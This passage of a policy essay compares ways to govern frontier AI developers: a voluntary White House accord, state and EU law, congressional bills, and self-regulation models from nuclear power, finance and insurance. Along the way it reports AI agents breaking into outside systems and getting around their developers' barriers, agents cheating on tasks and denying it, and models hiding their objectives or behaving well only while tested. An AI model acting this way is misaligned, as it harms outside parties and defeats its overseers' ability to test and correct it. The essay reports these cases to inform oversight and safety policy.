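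| An independent board committee that receives reports from both and oversees the fixes | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise to be careful. From 1 January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will comply even if the auditor reports in 2028. The standards due in January are internal, so two companies could have very different controls and both comply.

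The requirement to hire an auditor should be easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside evaluators, but may be harder for the other four. Even at Anthropic, METR did not test the security reforms for its November report, so having an evaluator doesn't mean anyone has assessed the controls the accord describes.

An internal safety team is useful only if managers listen to it. As the companies were making their commitments, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The board committee could give a worried safety team a way around those executives, but only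 if it meets often and its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

### Morally binding

The accord has no penalties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Trump, however, called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Besides pointing to what the companies stand to lose, Trump mainly argued that frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. This resembles Kidd's point that insiders know more than officials. But the accord itself relies on outsiders to assess each company's controls, and METR, an outsider, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

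Trump also said that the authorities would "nab" anyone who misused the models, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is notable because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is one of the few federal bodies that might punish a broken safety promise.

The companies describe the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". But Anthropic has warned investors that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which suggests there is a conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was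 more cautious than Huang at the White House and spoke of "very real risks".

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. He reasons that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. As in the chemical plant example, society's loss differs from the owner's, and the accord does nothing directly to close that gap. The accord could still do some good by drawing attention to precautions that already pay for themselves, some of which OpenAI and Anthropic had missed before the summer.

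Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, nor has any foreign developer. If the accord restores trust in AI, they will benefit without having promised anything. The signatories may not mind much while the promises are easy to keep. But if an auditor told one of them to delay a model by three months, it would have to weigh that advice against competition from companies that had never agreed to an audit.

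### A standards body without a supervisor

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies, all signatories, wanted to go further and create a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They based it on FINRA, the supervised self-regulator for US stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

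The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body's lack of a supervisor is therefore at least partly the government's choice, and it would be unfair to see it as just an attempt by the companies to avoid scrutiny.

US law requires most stockbrokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. No law would require AI developers to join the new authority, and reports of the plan include no details of how it would punish members. As currently designed, it would have FINRA's tasks but not its powers, much like NERC before Congress acted in 2005.

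The authority's most important job may turn out to be certifying auditors. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, and strict certification standards could stop companies from hiring lenient ones. But the companies that founded the authority would help decide who was qualified to audit them. Weak certification could be worse than none, because it would make a lenient auditor look respectable.

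It would also be the companies' second joint safety body, after the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in July 2023. The new plan suggests that the forum's founders think it is not enough.

Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation in the days around the report. The companies also asked for more than self-regulation. Stan notes that on 23 September Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow its work, and asked for standards that apply within countries and across borders. A careful company has a commercial reason to want such standards, because they would bind rivals that no private body could force to join.

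### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report, describes them as covering transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' written accounts of how they handle severe risks. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

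| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

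AEI argues that laws should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies also cannot withdraw from these laws, as they can from the accord. But each company still writes its own framework, so the laws can expose a weak framework more easily than improve it. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, although the first is not due until 2028.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. Like the $40,000 fine at Peach Bottom, it is probably too small to change a decision about whether to release a model.

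### Whether the companies had to report the break-ins

Only California's law was in force when the models broke into outside systems, and it does not require developers to report every break-in. They must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report any loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins, and the damage disclosed so far is much less than $1 billion.

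The law also covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents come closest to meeting this definition, because they got around OpenAI's barriers in a test that wasn't designed to see whether they would. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether catastrophe had become more likely. The four cases Anthropic disclosed fit the definition less well, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

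The public therefore seems to have learned of the break-ins mainly because Hugging Face and the developers chose to disclose them. High reporting thresholds keep officials from being overwhelmed by reports of minor faults, but they also exclude most near misses, which NASA's reporting system for pilots was built to collect. New York's shorter deadline will not help with incidents below the threshold.

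Lawsuits may cover incidents that the reporting rules do not. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's law on unauthorised access to computer data. The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have to pay for more of the harm to outsiders.

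### The European Union

European law has much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers under the AI Act, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

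The Commission may soon use these powers in response to the break-ins. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Act might not cover the testing during which these models did their damage. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think its research exemption includes a developer's tests of how well a model can hack. If they are right, the Act would apply to a model only once customers could buy it.

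### Approval without a law

The US government also influences which models companies release, though no statute clearly authorizes it to. On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order asking developers to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. Cameron calls this a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The order also asked companies to work with officials to choose trusted partners, who would get early access to the models so they could better secure critical infrastructure.

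*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch. Anthropic had been choosing for itself which organisations could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. By July, both companies needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to a CNBC report cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

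In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for evaluating new models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

The administration may also have made some incident reports compulsory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) says the administration ordered AI companies on 9 October to report security incidents and fix their causes. This account relies on two sources and identifies no penalty, so it is weak evidence of a binding rule.

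Informal control like this, which is neither self-regulation nor statutory regulation, has the clear advantage of speed. Officials can ask a company to hold back a model without waiting for Congress, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has reason to agree. But outsiders can't see what test a model has to pass, or tell whether officials delayed it because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to using "potentially legally questionable authorities" that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process. It wants Congress to replace them with legislation as soon as possible.

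Officials' approval of the companies' lists of partners also weakens the administration's case for self-policing. Officials would have less need to approve these lists if fear of losing everything were enough to keep the companies careful.

### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that rapid technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive".

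Hashim and colleagues judge that three bills now deal seriously with frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what a model has to pass.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
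|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| What a model must pass | No binding federal safety standards | Standards set by the government | A licensing process before release |

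Trahan introduced FRONTIER, the oldest bill, in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Obernolte's office said the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. That version included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, a far stronger deterrent than New York's fine. Congress's auditors would also have reported every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the AI industry.

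In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticised the July bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, the July bill's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revised version, possibly because of this change.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI bill published an outline on 19 November and a draft in early December. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the chemical plant example, such liability would bring the amount the owner expects to pay closer to the full harm to society. The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues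 think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

Jacobs gives the simplest reason for the bill: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The first claim is too sweeping, since nuclear companies do police one another, though under a strong regulator. Maloy argues more modestly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" and that someone outside should check it.

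Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. Schiff welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law to require them everywhere.

### Whether the bills would have caught the break-ins

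MONITOR's licence applies when a company wants to release a model. The Hugging Face incident mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the licence alone would probably not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. That requirement comes closer to covering the incident, but OpenAI's agents were still in training and testing, which may come before internal use. The government evaluators stationed inside the company might have been more useful than the tests, because they could have noticed the warning signs in May if they had access to the right records and staff.

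Under SAFE AI's liability rule, OpenAI would be responsible for the damage if its agents broke into a company's servers, whether or not the model was on sale. But liability would still be weakest in the worst cases, because the damages could bankrupt the developer.

### What the companies would accept

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.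 Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

None of the summer's break-ins came close to those levels of harm, so officials could not have used the power without showing that something far worse was about to happen.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law would use up Congress's interest in the subject. Anthropic had already defended the draft to Politico as "sensible policies" that it had been urging on lawmakers since June. The draft would at least give companies the clear legal test that LawAI says they lack, though that test could still set the bar too high.

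The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws, in return for giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. ARI and its allies asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Developers understandably want to follow one set of rules instead of 50, but the states' rules are currently the only American statutes written for frontier models.

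### Prospects for a federal law

Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with this Congress. Democrats will control both houses in the next one, which should help similar bills pass, since most of the current sponsors are Democrats. Trump could still veto a bill, and Duball reported in September that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act as early as 1 April 2027, the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not apply until October 2028. The accord's auditors should have started work 21 months before that. During those 21 months, the auditors' findings and whether the companies act on them will matter more than anything in the bill.

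## How AI developers compare with industries that policed themselves well

Even if Congress acts quickly, AI developers in the United States will largely police themselves until late 2028. Several writers have looked for guidance from the industries that policed themselves best, especially nuclear power and aviation.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, which they turn into five recommendations for AI industry bodies and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can use developers' expertise to reduce risks without overburdening firms. They had two bodies in mind, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute. The government dismantled and repurposed the institute less than two years after creating it (*AI Governance*,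 2026).

Choosing these two industries makes voluntary schemes look better than they usually are. Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety also brought their industries' experts together but got weaker results. A researcher who looks only at successes can't tell which of their features mattered. Simpson and colleagues claim only that voluntary schemes can play an important part, which INPO's record supports. But INPO worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and no American agency has clear legal authority to stop an AI model.

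The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which companies would agree not to compete on safety. Aviation had an advantage because pilots, who can die in crashes, helped found that team. An engineer at an AI company is not harmed when a model breaks into someone else's servers, and so has less personal reason to report a near miss.

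### How FINRA gets its powers

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes supervised self-regulation modeled on FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a standards body on the same model, but without the government supervisor Thomas considers essential.

FINRA has power over brokers because they must be members. It can also inspect them, and a firm that objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and finally to the federal courts.

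The SEC has supervised bodies like FINRA since 1934. It requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, and it can block FINRA's rules. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Members' fees fund FINRA, whose $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

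Thomas wants Congress to create a similar agency for AI and to make every large developer join a body built on the Frontier Model Forum. For example, if a developer trained a model that scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the body's rules would require more tests before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could suspend and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court.

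The main attraction of compulsory membership is that no developer could get ahead by skipping the tests. In the example of the ten chemical plants, each owner was better off leaving the valves to the other nine, and compulsory membership would remove that choice. A law could also protect members from antitrust claims, which worried oil executives when they discussed working together on safety.

Thomas expects such a body to keep up with AI much better than Congress could. NERC, which has similar legal powers, has a less encouraging record. Its winter standard took about three years and three versions, partly because the industry voted against its drafts. Thomas would have a board set the rules instead of putting them to a vote of the industry, but every member would have a seat on that board. If the body had 12 members, the board would need 13 independent directors to give outsiders a majority.

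### Why banks lack a shared fate

FINRA also does a different job from the one Thomas has in mind. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova, 2011) describes bodies like FINRA as doing work that the SEC has in effect outsourced to them, mostly detailed supervision of brokers' everyday business. Finance had used this system for more than 70 years when the 2008 crisis came. The brokers' regulators had little authority over the mortgage lending behind the crisis, so they don't deserve much of the blame, but their record doesn't show that the model can prevent a catastrophe.

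Omarova, a law professor, wanted banks to take responsibility for preventing the next crisis. Nuclear and chemical companies began policing one another because they had become a "community of fate", in which each firm's future depended on how the others behaved. She argues that banks lack the incentives to do the same. One factor she examines is the public safety net. A bank that expects the government to rescue the financial system has less to fear from a rival's recklessness.

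Omarova also thinks that well-designed regulation could change the banks' incentives. If she is right, governments could help create a shared fate among AI developers without waiting for a disaster.

### Few firms, but not all of them

Frontier AI has so few firms that a supervisor could watch each one closely. Thomas expects an AI self-regulatory body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. The fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. In April 2026, every major AI developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

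A drawback of a small membership is that each developer would have far more influence over the body than a typical broker has over FINRA. To limit that influence, Thomas proposes independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene.

Firms outside the self-regulating group also matter more in AI than they did in nuclear power. A badly run reactor abroad could not take an American plant's customers, but Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download and run. If an American body delayed its members' models for testing, some customers could switch to the Chinese ones.

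### Whether one developer's accident hurts the others

Anthropic has told investors that a rival's accident could harm it, but the break-ins of 2026 do not seem to have driven many customers away. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, when it and OpenAI disclosed most of their incidents. Growth had been faster before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI was responsible for the best-known break-in, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to it.

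This is one blogger's interpretation, and both companies might have grown faster without the incidents. Barnett and King measured how an accident at one chemical company affected other companies' share prices. Researchers could not do the same for OpenAI and Anthropic when the break-ins became public, because neither company's shares were listed. Anthropic has since applied to list on Nasdaq. Once its shares trade, researchers can check whether the price falls when a competitor's model does damage.

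After an accident, governments may impose losses on more companies than customers do. After Three Mile Island, the NRC froze licences for companies uninvolved in the accident. The White House accord also applies to several companies, but signing a promise that carries no penalties costs a developer far less than an idle finished reactor costs its owner.

### Competing on speed

Companies find it hardest to keep safety out of competition when it delays their products. Thomas says that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release in response to competitive pressure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that holding back a model for more testing could affect the company's competitive position and customer relationships. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that Anthropic will slow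 down only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it developed AI that improves itself.

Anthropic could have accepted falling behind its competitors instead of weakening its safety commitments in February, so Thomas is too lenient in saying that competition left it no choice. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand by October, so it could have survived a delay of a few months. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can hardly afford unless its sales keep growing.

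Developers can cooperate more easily on measures that don't slow them down. A warning about a mountain near Dulles airport would not have helped one airline take another's passengers, so the airlines had no commercial reason to keep it secret. Similarly, when Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, it could encourage its rivals to search their own records with almost no harm to its own business. An agreement to release models later would be much more fragile, because any company that broke it would gain customers.

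### Measuring safety

INPO could grade nuclear plants partly because the industry agreed on what to count, such as emergency shutdowns. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes a plane airworthy. Developers also revise models so quickly that a model is still changing while auditors test it before release.

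The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, is a promising attempt at a common measure. Gray Swan runs the same tests on different companies' models and publishes the results. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results. Those for Anthropic's models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

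| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to embarrass a chief executive, and INPO's grades work through that kind of embarrassment. They also fit the results of the SAFE-Teen study of how chatbots treat teenagers, in which an OpenAI model had the lowest failure rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Downloadable models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. Nvidia signed the White House accord, so a signature is a poor guide to how a company's models behave.

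In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports a concern that cheating on a small task may be a sign of worse behavior to come. Anthropic's own experiment supports this, because a model it trained on tasks that rewarded cheating became willing to attack other systems.

But a good score can also mislead. OpenAI has the best results in the table, but its agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The tracker rates released models, and that incident mainly involved one that OpenAI never meant to release.

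A ranking also doesn't show how much cheating is acceptable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. If Gray Swan's scenarios are typical, even a 0.8% rate would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks.

Such measures could also become less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this may reduce the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned. Unlike a reactor under inspection, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better only until the test ends.

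### Who could punish a bad score

A nuclear company that ignored INPO risked losing its insurance and attracting the NRC's attention. AI developers' planned standards body has no comparable way to press them to comply, so the pressure may have to come from customers. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models. A large customer could refuse to buy a model that cheats half the time, much as Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier after OSHA publicised its violations.

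Customers have a direct interest in avoiding a model that passes off unfinished work as finished. They have less reason to care whether its developer runs dangerous tests on other models, and judging by third-quarter sales, most didn't mind much.

### What insurers could do

Insurers could put pressure on developers by charging careful ones less. Reddy, a blogger, describes how nuclear insurers sent their own engineers to inspect plants and used premiums to encourage improvements. But insurers are now pulling back from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. LawAI published a reply arguing for optimism.

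An insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is to set a sensible price. Reddy argues that nuclear insurers could do this because reactor designs changed slowly and engineers understood how they might fail. AI models change quickly, and there is no record of catastrophic accidents to base an estimate on. It could also be hard to prove that a model caused harm if, for example, its advice was only one of several steps towards a biological attack.

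Thomas draws a similar lesson from insurance against hacking. After decades of failure, insurers have recently made their customers safer, but mainly by insisting on old precautions such as installing software updates promptly. This seems more encouraging for AI than Thomas allows. Anthropic's break-ins involved internet connections left open by mistake, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that doesn't check for that.

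Insurance is less likely to prevent the worst accidents, because a policy may cover only a small part of the damage. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. Suppose an AI disaster would do $50 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an insurer has sold the developer a $500 million policy. Halving the risk would save society $250 million in an average year but save the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer would have little reason to insist on an expensive precaution, even if it knew which one to ask for.

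Reddy wants the government to cover losses too large for private insurers, because otherwise developers will spend too little on preventing accidents that would bankrupt them anyway. Public money would compensate the victims, but it would not give the developer any more to lose. It could even lead developers to take more risks, like banks that expect a rescue. To encourage care, the government would have to measure each developer's risk reliably and charge a premium that rose with it.

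### A backstop that might not last

A public body that can stop a dangerous model would do more for safety than one that pays for the damage. The European Commission already has some such powers. The fate of the US AI Safety Institute suggests that an American body might not last without a firm basis in law. *AI Governance* adds that bodies funded by industry tend to drift towards consensus, so they are a poor substitute.

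A government could also use its power over a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but in September an appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

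After a dispute like that, a developer might hesitate to tell a federal agency about its mistakes. *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article by a pilot, argues that people volunteer such information only if they believe it will make things safer, including for themselves. An AI agency could win some trust by letting a separate body collect reports of near misses, as NASA does for pilots. A right of appeal to the courts, like the one FINRA's members have, would also help.

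### Too fast for statute, too dangerous for trial and error

The speed of AI development, which opponents of legislation fairly raise, is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute. Thomas, who wants binding rules, accepts that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. But a duty to admit inspectors or report a break-in does not go out of date when a new model appears. Companies can also be slow to act even when they have no legislature to wait for. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, and the company's agents were still able to break into Hugging Face in July.

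Supporters of legislation have an equally serious objection to relying on what worked in older industries, which is that AI developers may not get the chance to learn from an accident. Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil all learned from accidents that didn't threaten humanity's survival, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Lawsuits and lost customers couldn't correct such a mistake, and they would come too late to prevent many smaller disasters as well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models.

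The same objection applies to legislators who wait for a disaster, as Congress did with chemical plants, electricity grids and the 737 MAX. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* gives some reason to hope that legislators won't need one this time. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, other leading developers tightened restrictions on their own models, and even some people who normally oppose regulation began to consider requiring approval before release. So evidence of what a model can do may sometimes prompt changes that took a disaster in other industries. But this works only for dangers that somebody thinks to test for, and OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would escape.
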